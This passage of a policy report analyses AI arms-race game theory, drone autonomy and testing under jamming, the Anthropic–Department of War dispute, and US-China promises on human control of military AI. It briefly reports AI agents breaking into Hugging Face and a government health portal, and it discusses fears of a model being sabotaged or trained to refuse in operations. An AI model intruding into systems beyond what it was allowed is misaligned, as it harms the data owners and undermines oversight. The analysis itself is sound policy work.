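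Better knowledge of the technology itself can also increase the danger. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, enmity is 0.3 and one state leads. Neither state uses the most powerful version if each deployment carries a risk of disaster above about 20 percent, but both always use it if the risk is below about 17 percent. A safety improvement that cuts the risk from 21 to 16 percent can therefore make an eventual disaster more likely. Once both states are using the most powerful version, further safety improvements reduce the danger.

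### A race without mistrust

Abraham and colleagues model a race between two countries but leave out differences in knowledge. The countries are racing to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. The country that gets there first receives A, and the other receives B. Each can develop AGI at a normal pace or accelerate by spending less on reducing risks. If either accelerates, both eventually suffer a shared loss from the resulting danger, called *H* here to distinguish it from the cost of caution.

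Two countries that make the same choice have equal chances of finishing first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to *x*. Accelerating against a cautious rival therefore pays when

(0.5 − *x*)(A − B) > *H*

With A = 100, B = 20 and *x* = 0.3, the gain from accelerating is 0.2 × 80, or 16. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if *H* is below 16 and an assurance game if it is above 16. The trust threshold in the assurance game is 16/*H*, which is 80 percent when *H* is 20 and 40 percent when *H* is 40.

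Mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium however large *H* is, because a country whose rival is accelerating will incur *H* anyway and may as well accelerate too to improve its chance of winning. This assumes that a second reckless country adds nothing to the danger created by the first. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two reckless countries were more dangerous than one.

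The model also assumes that both countries have the same information and agree about the benefits and risks, which separates incentives from mistrust. When *H* is below 16, the countries race even though neither has misjudged the other, and telling them more about each other would not change their incentives. When *H* is above 16, the remaining problem is that neither knows what the other will choose. The model does not cover cases where one government estimates *H* at 10 and the other at 30, or where each misjudges what the other believes.

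In a repeated version, the countries invest round after round, and there is a probability *q* that AGI does not arrive in a given round. Until it does, each country earns an interim return, which is C if both are cautious and F for a country that accelerates alone. If each must commit to one pace from the start, mutual caution is stable when

((1 − *q*)/*q*) × [(0.5 − *x*)(A − B) − *H*] < C − F

If *H* is 10, as in the earlier example, the expression in square brackets is 6. Caution then needs to bring an interim advantage of only about 0.67 per round when *q* is 0.9, but 6 when *q* is 0.5. Restraint is therefore harder to maintain once AGI seems close. Countries that can change pace might also deter each other by threatening to accelerate permanently after any violation, but such a threat works only if they can detect violations.

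### Is it a race, and which game is it?

Some scholars object to calling any of this an arms race. Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* uses Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, in which two states' military spending grows abnormally fast because they are competing. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year and arms-race growth at more than 10 percent. By one estimate, the US Defense Department spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put AI's share at roughly 1 percent and described the contest between the United States and China as an "adoption competition".

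These figures show that AI was not driving up total defence spending, so it does not meet Wallace's test. They are weaker evidence about the danger, because a new technology can be dangerous long before it takes up much of a budget. Emery-Xu and colleagues distinguish competition to develop a new weapon from competition to build more of an existing one. Their model requires only that winning brings an advantage and haste brings a risk. Scharre accepts that military competition in AI could have both features, and he calls it a security dilemma.

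His practical objection is that talk of an arms race may persuade other states to skip tests. The label also affects domestic politics. A Lawfare article criticising the idea of a race to be won at all costs quotes politicians and lobbyists who used competition with China as an argument against regulating AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that only Washington seems to be promoting the story of a race to superintelligence. If so, American officials may be preparing for a race that China has not joined, and their preparations may give China a reason to join it.

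A separate dispute is whether the parties are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt (also called an assurance game). *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI systems, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. In one scenario, a defence minister is negotiating limits on drones that can kill without human approval. The minister does best by accelerating while the rival keeps to the limits.

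*The Manhattan Trap* treats a race to superintelligence as a stag hunt because of its dangers. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that racing makes the technology itself more dangerous, because it leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability and draws people and computing power into improving performance. An essay in TIME argues that the AI itself might win such a race.

The two games can therefore apply to different technologies. A government that expects faster drones to cause a few more accidents may be in a prisoner's dilemma over drones, but it may be in a stag hunt over a system that it thinks could destroy it. Abraham and colleagues' condition separates the two games, but it depends on *H*, which nobody has measured. One rival can also meet the condition while the other does not, as in the Subversion world of Roussel and colleagues.

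Some company leaders have said they are in a stag hunt. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and he answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer it, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. These statements are cheap talk, but *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses them as the starting point for a model of what such companies would need to know about each other.

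### Knowing what a rival does

In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms keep advancing a technology until each decides to stop for good. Going further raises a firm's profits but also the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits forever. If another month of progress would raise all future profits by 2 percent but carry a 3 percent risk of disaster, a firm whose rival has stopped would stop too. If each firm can also see immediately when the other stops, either can safely stop first because it knows the other will follow. So in every equilibrium, both firms stop by the point where the risk begins to outweigh the gain.

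This result depends on firms having information about each other's conduct. If each firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a long delay, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain, even though both would have preferred to stop together. With faster but imperfect detection, both eventually stop, but each wants to stop second, so they develop the technology further than they would if they could observe each other perfectly.

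A rival's capability can also be evidence of how it has behaved. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a fixed speed. If racing is risky enough, firms that start level do better by keeping pace with safety research than by racing forever. For example, suppose that racing together raises both firms' profits by 20 percent a year and safety research moves at half the firms' top speed. Keeping pace is then better if racing carries a disaster risk of at least about 10 percent a year. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium. At intermediate risk, racing and restraint are both possible, and at high risk racing is no longer an equilibrium.

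In this model, hiding new capabilities until release makes restraint harder, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' result because capability comes from different sources in the two models. Armstrong's teams receive theirs by chance, so learning it reveals only how close the race is. Fudenberg and Koh's firms build theirs through their own decisions, so a sudden jump shows that a firm has stopped holding back. A company's latest test results may reveal both how close the race is, which encourages a rival close behind to cut corners, and whether the company has kept a promise to slow down.

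Even good information about a rival's conduct can make a race more dangerous when trust is limited. In another version of *Racing to Ruin*, each firm thinks its rival might be a type that never stops. If trust is low, both firms race until disaster. If it is high, two firms willing to stop rarely race forever. At levels of trust in between, stopping immediately and racing to disaster are both equilibria. Faster detection can at first eliminate the better equilibrium, because a firm loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped. Stopping immediately becomes an equilibrium again only when detection is faster still.

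*Racing to Ruin* also assumes that a firm that has stopped can never start again. A firm that stopped work on drone software could resume it, so a rival would have to keep checking.

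## How do cost and rivalry affect testing and human control in military AI?

In the war in Ukraine, keeping a drone under human control can make an attack fail, because radio jamming often cuts the drone off from its pilot just before the strike.

### Why jamming favours autonomy

A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, cites an unattributed estimate that drones cause about 70 percent of Russian casualties. Many of these drones are small aircraft that a pilot steers into a target using video from the drone's camera. The drone needs one radio link to send video and another to receive commands.

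Both links tend to fail near the target. As the drone descends, trees, hills and buildings come between it and the pilot, and it gets closer to any jammer the target carries. In open air, the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. If the pilot is 10 kilometres from the drone and transmits with the same power as the jammer, the jamming is 100 times stronger than the pilot's commands when the drone is 1 kilometre from the jammer, and 10,000 times stronger at 100 metres. Switching frequencies can help the pilot, but the jammer's advantage still grows as the drone approaches.

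At 25 metres per second, a drone covers the last 500 metres in 20 seconds. If it loses its radio links to the pilot at that point, it will probably miss a moving vehicle. With terminal guidance, the pilot selects the target while the links still work. The software then tracks the target by comparing each camera image with the one before, and steers the drone towards it. This doesn't require a radio link, so a jammer can't interrupt it.

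Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence institute, estimated in February 2025 that 60–80 percent of Ukraine's piloted attack drones failed to reach their targets. A month later, Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported that autonomous navigation raised the success rate from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the two accounts differ on how often drones succeed without autonomy. Hit rates also change as each side adapts its radios and jammers.

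Ukraine's defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million such drones in 2025 for roughly $2.6 billion, or about $580 each. At that price, each hit costs about $3,900 if 15 percent of drones succeed and $770 if 75 percent do. Even if guidance added $200 to the price of each drone, a hit at the 75 percent rate would cost about $1,040. On Bondar's figures, keeping a pilot in control until impact could require about five times as many drones for each hit.

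Ukraine would bear this cost of caution even if a person steered every Russian drone, because the cost comes from Russian jammers.

### How human control shrinks

A pilot who picks a target and lets software handle the last 20 seconds gives up little control, mainly the chance to call off the strike if a civilian appears or the soldiers surrender. But if jammers reach further, the software must take over earlier, perhaps before the pilot can see any target, in which case it must find one itself.

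A good hit rate on military vehicles is no evidence that the software can avoid selecting civilian ones. Suppose it recognises 95 percent of military vehicles but also mistakes 2 percent of civilian vehicles for military ones. On a road at the front where 90 of every 100 vehicles are military, only about one in 430 of the vehicles it selects will be civilian. In a town where 5 of every 100 are military, more than a quarter will be. A commander who gets acceptable results with the software at the front could therefore kill many civilians by using it in the town.

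A military can keep a pilot in control of a drone despite jamming. Both sides in Ukraine use some drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which carries video and commands without radio, so the pilot stays in control until impact. But the cable adds weight, limits range and can snag or break. Better cables would make it easier for each side to keep human control without having to trust the other.

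A shortage of people also limits human control. If a person needs 20 seconds to check each target, approving 30 strikes takes one person ten minutes of undivided attention. Approving all 30 within 20 seconds takes 30 people. The Defense Innovation Unit, a US military office that buys commercial technology, says on its *Autonomous Warfare* page that it aims to buy fast, drive down costs and overwhelm the adversary with "unmanned mass". The more unmanned systems a military uses, the more it costs to have a person approve each strike.

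Testing takes time as well as money. To be 95 percent confident that a drone fails dangerously less than once in 1,000 flights, testers need about 3,000 flights without a dangerous failure. If each flight used up a $580 drone, the drones would cost about $1.7 million. Repeating the series in 20 combinations of weather, terrain and jamming would take 60,000 flights and about $35 million in drones. A large military can afford that, but the software may be obsolete by the time the tests are finished.

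Ukraine's drone commander, Robert Brovdi, similarly observed in September 2026 that new drone technology can appear before the military has finished buying the previous generation (quoted in Ryan, *Project Agincourt and the New US Autonomous Warfare Command*). If each update also needs a complete set of new tests, a military must either fight with old software or test less.

### The case for moving faster

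Defenders of autonomy argue that being cautious about it can also lead to deaths. A drone that loses its pilot's signal may come down anywhere, but one that can guide itself can still hit the vehicle the pilot chose. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines could sometimes behave more humanely than soldiers, because they need not shoot first to protect themselves and do not act out of fear or anger. Using machines at the front also saves the lives of the people they replace.

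Suppose a guidance kit would save 20 soldiers a month. Delaying its use for a three-month test would mean 60 deaths the kit could have prevented. If the test has a 10 percent chance of catching a flaw that would kill 300 people, it saves 30 lives on average, so the army would save more lives by using the kit at once. But if the flaw could start a wider war and kill 10,000, the test saves 1,000 lives on average. The case for skipping the test is therefore strongest for weapons that can do only limited damage, and weakens quickly as the worst possible failure grows.

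Testing and use can also overlap. An army could let the software steer towards targets that pilots have chosen, in an area without civilians, while still testing whether the software can choose targets itself. This would save some of the 60 soldiers without exposing a town to untested software.

### The American strategy of January 2026

The United States is not under the same pressure as Ukraine, but its leaders have adopted a wartime approach to AI. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads what the administration now calls the Department of War, sent a strategy memorandum to senior officials and commanders. In it he describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and asks them to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). Alignment is how reliably an AI system does what its developers and users intend.

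The memorandum lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate where they inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding. The list also includes contracting, hiring and permission to connect software to military networks. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that is not set by statute. Hegseth also wants the department to be able to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release, and he makes this a primary criterion for future purchases.

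If the same deadline applied to the drone software in the earlier example, testers would have to complete 2,000 flights a day. The memorandum does not set such a deadline for weapons or abolish testing. It orders more simulation, field experiments and criteria for "robust experimentation", but does not specify when a person must approve a strike. The department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons called for rigorous testing and appropriate human judgement over the use of force. Hegseth does not say whether the board may waive any part of that directive.

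The Pentagon's AI strategy requires monthly reports on its main projects to focus on deployment speed and cycle time. Hegseth also orders measures of "mission impact" and ties future funding to them, but he orders no comparable measure of failures or accidents. Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s AI Surge Is a Reckless Unviable Defense Strategy* therefore slightly overstates the problem when it says that the strategy measures success by how fast the military adopts technology and not by how reliable the technology is. An official whose budget depends on use and speed could lose funding by being cautious, even if the country as a whole would gain from another month of testing.

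The department had already weakened one source of independent evidence. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered cuts to the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983 to oversee weapons tests under realistic conditions. The order would reduce its staff from 94 to 46 and remove its contractors. Hegseth said a review had found redundant and non-essential functions, and the department expected to save more than $300 million a year.

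The armed services still run their own tests. But the people who manage a weapons programme know more about its faults than anyone else and want it to succeed, like a company facing its regulator. The test office exists to check what they report, and it now has fewer staff.

According to Inside Government Contracts' *The Pentagon’s New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (2026), the budget request for fiscal year 2027 includes about $54 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which previously received about $226 million. The expected saving from the test office is less than 1 percent of that request, so a shortage of money cannot explain why the department would test its drones less.

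On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that his department needs legislation from Congress and hopes to establish the command by 1 October 2027. Until then, a team called Project Agincourt will try out ways for troops, engineers and companies to develop weapons together. *SOUTHCOM establishes Autonomous Warfare Command* (U.S. Southern Command, 2026) describes a separate command with the same name that serves a single region.

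Ryan summarises the two-page memorandum that set up the project. It explicitly calls for faster learning, and the new command is to have its own staff, budget, purchasing powers and career paths. None of the provisions he lists concerns testing standards or human approval. The command may still address both, and bringing scattered drone programmes together could make common tests easier. Engineers who hear from troops within days may also find faults that a test range would miss.

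### What China and Russia have said

Chinese and Russian leaders have also called for military AI, though usually in more general terms. China's 2019 defence white paper said that intelligent warfare was on the horizon. Xi Jinping's report to the 2022 Communist Party congress called for faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities. Vladimir Putin told Russian students in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Russia has since created a drone organisation within its armed forces, as Ukraine has.

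These statements show ambition, but unlike Hegseth's, none compares the danger of delay with the danger of unreliable AI. They are therefore poor evidence of how much testing either military does, or whether its commanders would give up human approval. Russia's actions in Ukraine are better evidence of its willingness to use drones than of its standards for software.

American planners therefore have to guess how cautious their rivals are, while a Chinese officer can read in Hegseth's memorandum that the United States intends to move fast and sees some testing as an obstacle.

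### Anthropic and the Department of War

The department's push for speed also brought it into conflict with Anthropic, a supplier that makes the Claude AI models. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

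The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives each side's reasons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, given how grave a mistake could be. He also argued that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. The company also objected on principle, saying that dropping the limits would contradict its founding purpose. Hegseth held that the department needed the models for every lawful purpose and that a supplier should have no veto over military operations.

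At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave it three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a source of danger to military systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with it. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

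Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, gave the department's reasons in a four-page memorandum. He called Claude a "black box controlled by a hostile party" and warned that Anthropic might disable or alter it during a military operation. He complained that the company wanted an approval role in operations, that it had become hostile in the press, and that one of its leaders had questioned a military use of Claude that the contract allowed. Michael later explained that by "approval role" he meant Anthropic's proposal that the department call the company to request exceptions to the company's limits.

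Each party had private information that the other wanted. Anthropic knew more about how it had trained Claude, and the department could not be sure that Claude would follow instructions in battle. Anthropic, in turn, could not see how the department used Claude. Once it had delivered the model, Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the limits in the contract, so even if the department had accepted them, Anthropic would have had to trust it to keep them.

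The two sides also had opposed interests, because the department wanted freedom to do things Anthropic did not want to support. Perfect information would not have resolved that conflict, but it could have settled the narrower question of whether Anthropic could sabotage a model already in use.

Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a deployed model. Claude does not change by itself, and the department and its cloud providers test each new version before approving it for use. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect, so its case depended on distrust of Anthropic. On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She added that the department could choose another supplier.

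On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result in a separate case. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, two of the three judges found "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic was able and willing to enforce its contractual limits through training, so the department could reasonably fear that a defence system built on Claude would "fail to engage". The majority also held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI policy.

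Much of the difference between the two rulings comes from the statutes they apply. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the statute in Lin's case requires a risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. The statute before the appeals court covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that manipulation does not always imply a bad motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant to guard against threats such as foreign sabotage, not against an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product.

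The rulings also address different points in time. A supplier that has no access to a model after delivery can still train it beforehand to refuse certain tasks. Testing could reveal many such refusals, and Lin noted that the government had not explained in its records why its own tests would be inadequate. But tests cannot cover every order a commander might give in a war. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, the America First Policy Institute argued more broadly that a supplier able to withhold, alter or condition access creates a risk even if it does not intend sabotage.

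The government's behaviour fits poorly with a fear of sabotage. Before Hegseth called Anthropic's product a danger, he had considered compelling the company to supply it. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement. Several agencies later worked with Anthropic on Mythos, a model that finds weaknesses in software. The events are easier to explain as a dispute about control, in which distrust made compromise harder.

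Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI, a competitor, says its contracts with the department also rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. If the limits are as similar in practice as they sound, the department can accept some restrictions from a supplier it trusts. But similarly worded limits can differ in who decides what they mean, and Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's agreement as "safety theater" in an internal memo leaked in March.

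The case was still open in late November 2026. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it, and Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reported the government's opposition on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

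In September, the US Department of Defense was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Yet on 1 December, *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (unwire.hk, 2026) reported that vetted security teams in the US public sector could use a new version of Anthropic's Mythos on a government cloud service.

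Whatever the courts decide, the dispute has shown other suppliers that caution might lose them military business. Seventeen former national security officials warned the appeals court that no company can promise safe products if any safeguard the department dislikes may lead to such a designation, as MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports. A supplier that fears this loss may not share its doubts about a model, and the department would then know less about what it is buying.

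### Does distrust of rivals cause the loss of caution?

If distrust is what makes a military give up caution, it should stay cautious when it is certain that its rival will. In Ukraine, each side would probably use terminal guidance even if it were certain the other would not, because the jamming would continue and guided drones would still hit more often. Distrust may matter more for the next step, letting software choose targets, since each side might hold back if it were sure the other would too.

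The American case is less clear. Hegseth's memorandum mentions a race and adversaries, but it names no rival country and gives no evidence that any rival has reduced testing or human control. It claims that the United States is already ahead and attributes the race partly to the pace of commercial AI. Such evidence may be in the memorandum's classified annex.

Some of the strategy would make sense without any rival. One project gives AI models to the department's three million personnel, many of whom could use them for ordinary office work. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports Michael's view that the department has long used too little AI, which is a reason to speed up regardless of what China does. Hegseth justified the cuts to the test office as a way to remove duplication. But his claim that slowness is more dangerous than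 imperfect alignment is hard to understand unless an enemy might be faster. Distrust of rivals is probably also part of the reason for the work on drone swarms and battle planning.

Survey experiments can separate the effect of rivalry from the effect of wanting to protect troops, because researchers decide at random what each person reads. Michael Horowitz ran two such experiments with Americans for *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016). People who read that other countries or armed groups were developing autonomous weapons were significantly more supportive of the United States developing them. People were also much more willing to use the weapons when doing so would protect American troops.

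Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka later found that Americans' attitudes also depend heavily on whether they think autonomous weapons make more mistakes than weapons under human control. This suggests that some people who oppose these weapons would accept them if tests showed they were more accurate. It also gives a government that wants public support a reason to test them and publish the results.

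These experiments show that a rival's weapons can change people's opinions, not just give them an excuse for opinions they already hold. But members of the public do not decide when a weapon is ready, and officials may respond differently. People who want the United States to develop drones to match China's may also still want it to test them before using them.

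## What have military powers agreed about AI, and what are the promises worth?

Between November 2024 and November 2026, the United States and China agreed that people should control the use of nuclear weapons. According to the United States, they also agreed that people should control major military operations. Most other countries called for negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. None of the resulting promises is legally binding or gives one side a way to check whether the other is keeping it.

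### Human control of nuclear weapons

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. According to the White House, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that the official Chinese summary made the same point, and that the two countries had not taken such a step on AI and nuclear arms before. It was unclear whether further talks would follow.

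The promise covers only the decision to use the weapons. Either side could still use AI to detect incoming missiles or to advise a president who has ten minutes to respond. The president would make the final decision, but might depend on software for everything he knew about the attack.

The promise to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons is fairly believable because states give up little by keeping it. Few leaders want to hand over the power to start a nuclear war, and a machine that started one by mistake would endanger its owner as well as the enemy. Leaders are tempted to automate mainly because they fear a surprise attack could kill them before they can respond. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for that situation, although by most accounts it left the final decision to officers in a bunker.

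Nuclear powers have been less willing to accept such limits in a wider forum. In 2025 the UN General Assembly passed Resolution 80/23 on the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons. Every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singaporean research institute. The commentary suggests that these states do not want anyone to impose conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. A government can support human control and still object to a resolution about it, so the votes are not evidence that any of these states has given up that control.

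### What did Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen?

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI, or "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI. Bessent added that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he later described the agreement in the same interview as a rule that nobody should launch a major military operation without a human involved.

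China's state news agency, Xinhua, gave a different account, which appears in China Military's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). In it, Xi says the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against the safety risks of AI, and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Xinhua does not mention military decisions, and it presents the remark as Xi's view, not as an agreement between the two leaders.

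The accounts are compatible, because keeping all AI under human control would include military AI, but only the American one contains a specific military promise. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that neither government put that promise in a written statement after the talks. Trump told reporters that he and Xi would create "some joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

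Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained what counts as a major action or how anyone would monitor compliance. Even Bessent's own descriptions would lead to different rules for drones.

| Use of AI | If humans must be involved in any military decision | If humans must be involved in launching major operations |
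|---|---|---|
| An officer approves every target | Allowed | Allowed |
| An officer launches 300 drones, and their software picks the targets | Probably forbidden | Allowed |
| A patrol drone decides by itself to attack a boat | Forbidden | Allowed, unless one attack is "major" |
| Software orders a missile attack on a port | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Under the weaker rule, a military could stop requiring approval for individual drone strikes without breaking its promise, as long as an officer ordered each large attack. The rule would still have some value because it would forbid software from starting a war with a major attack.

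Human involvement can also mean little in practice. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. He warned that unless leaders clearly define which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

### A channel for AI incidents

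Trump and Xi agreed at their Washington summit in September 2026 to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents", in the Chinese foreign ministry's wording. The White House described this agreement in similar terms. The two leaders also agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI.

Earlier in the year, AI agents built with OpenAI's models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face and an Australian government health data portal. If such agents entered a Chinese power grid, Beijing would have to decide whether it was under attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, wrote that it was unclear how Washington or Beijing could assure the other that such an intrusion was not deliberate.

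The governments have not published a threshold for sending an alert. The investor Stephen Wu asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an intrusion using AI or a market crash, and who would staff the line on each side. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

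Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the American and Chinese governments would each first need to make their own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments could then agree on when to alert each other. Without these reporting rules, an American official may be unable to warn Beijing about an accident because the company responsible has not disclosed it.

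It is unclear whether the US-China AI dialogue met again in November as planned. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that the first round took place in September as part of the two countries' trade talks. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported on 21 November that Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng had led that round and that both sides had confirmed the next one for 27 November. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as due that month.

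Bessent had said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. This could help even if they do not trust each other, because each can try out a method for itself. Faster tests would also let both sides be cautious with less delay.

### Lessons from the hotline and the Incidents at Sea Agreement

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after messages between their leaders had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. The hotline gave each side a faster way to explain its military conduct, but neither promised to change that conduct.

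In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying towards the area to investigate. Soviet forces could have seen the aircraft but might have misunderstood their purpose.

An AI incident would be harder to explain, because a deliberate attacker would also claim it was an accident. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 30 percent chance that an intrusion is a deliberate American attack. If Washington would deny an attack whether or not it had launched one, its denial should not change that estimate.

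But suppose that Washington also sends a working method for stopping the agents. It might send one 90 percent of the time after an accident, but only 10 percent of the time after a deliberate attack, because sharing the method would ruin the attack. Receiving the method should then lower Beijing's estimate of the chance that the incident was deliberate to about 5 percent. A hotline is therefore more useful if the two sides use it to send information that an attacker would not want to share, and not only denials.

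The other side also has to answer, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. The two militaries now have a working group on crisis communication, which met in Washington on 2–3 November 2026 (Global Times, 2026). If an incident involved military drones, this group might be more useful than a dialogue led by economic officials.

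The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement went further than the hotline by regulating conduct. American and Soviet warships had been following each other closely, and some had collided. The two governments agreed that ships watching each other would stay far enough apart to avoid a collision and would not simulate attacks by aiming their weapons at passing ships. Naval officers met every year to review the agreement. The agreement did not limit the number of ships or weapons on either side.

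Captains could often see whether the other side was following these rules. They also lost little by following the rules themselves, for example by keeping their guns pointed away, even if the other captain did not. But the agreement covered only the high seas. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in Soviet territorial waters in the Black Sea, where the two governments disagreed about the right of passage.

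Similar rules could work for some uses of drones. Two navies could agree to keep their drones a set distance from each other's crewed ships and not to stage mock attacks, and their radar operators could often see whether the other side complied. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an agreement on autonomous systems modelled partly on the 1972 one. But radar cannot show whether a person approves a drone's strikes, so these rules would do more to prevent dangerous encounters than to preserve human control.

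### The A Coruña summit

In February 2026, 85 countries met in A Coruña, Spain, for the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reports that only 35 signed the declaration at first, and that the United States and China did not. By late February, 40 had signed. More than 50 countries had endorsed the declaration from the first summit, in 2023, and more than 60 had endorsed the one from the second, in 2024. RSIS says that the United States supported both earlier declarations and China supported only the first, but Dawn reports that China endorsed neither.

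The declaration's signatories affirmed 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and robust testing. They also encouraged governments to share information about how they oversee military AI "where consistent with national security". Each government can decide when that exception applies, and the declaration is not legally binding.

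An independent commission had recommended a permanent forum for dialogue and a legally binding agreement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but the final text contains neither. RSIS thinks states are wary of setting up new international bodies because of the running costs.

Dutch Defence Minister Ruben Brekelmans said that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted responsible restrictions but did not want to limit themselves more than their adversaries did. If he meant the term strictly, an unenforced declaration cannot solve the problem. But his description also fits an assurance game, in which reassurance that rivals will limit themselves too could be enough. Brekelmans also said that rapid progress by Russia and China made it more urgent to develop military AI and to use it responsibly.

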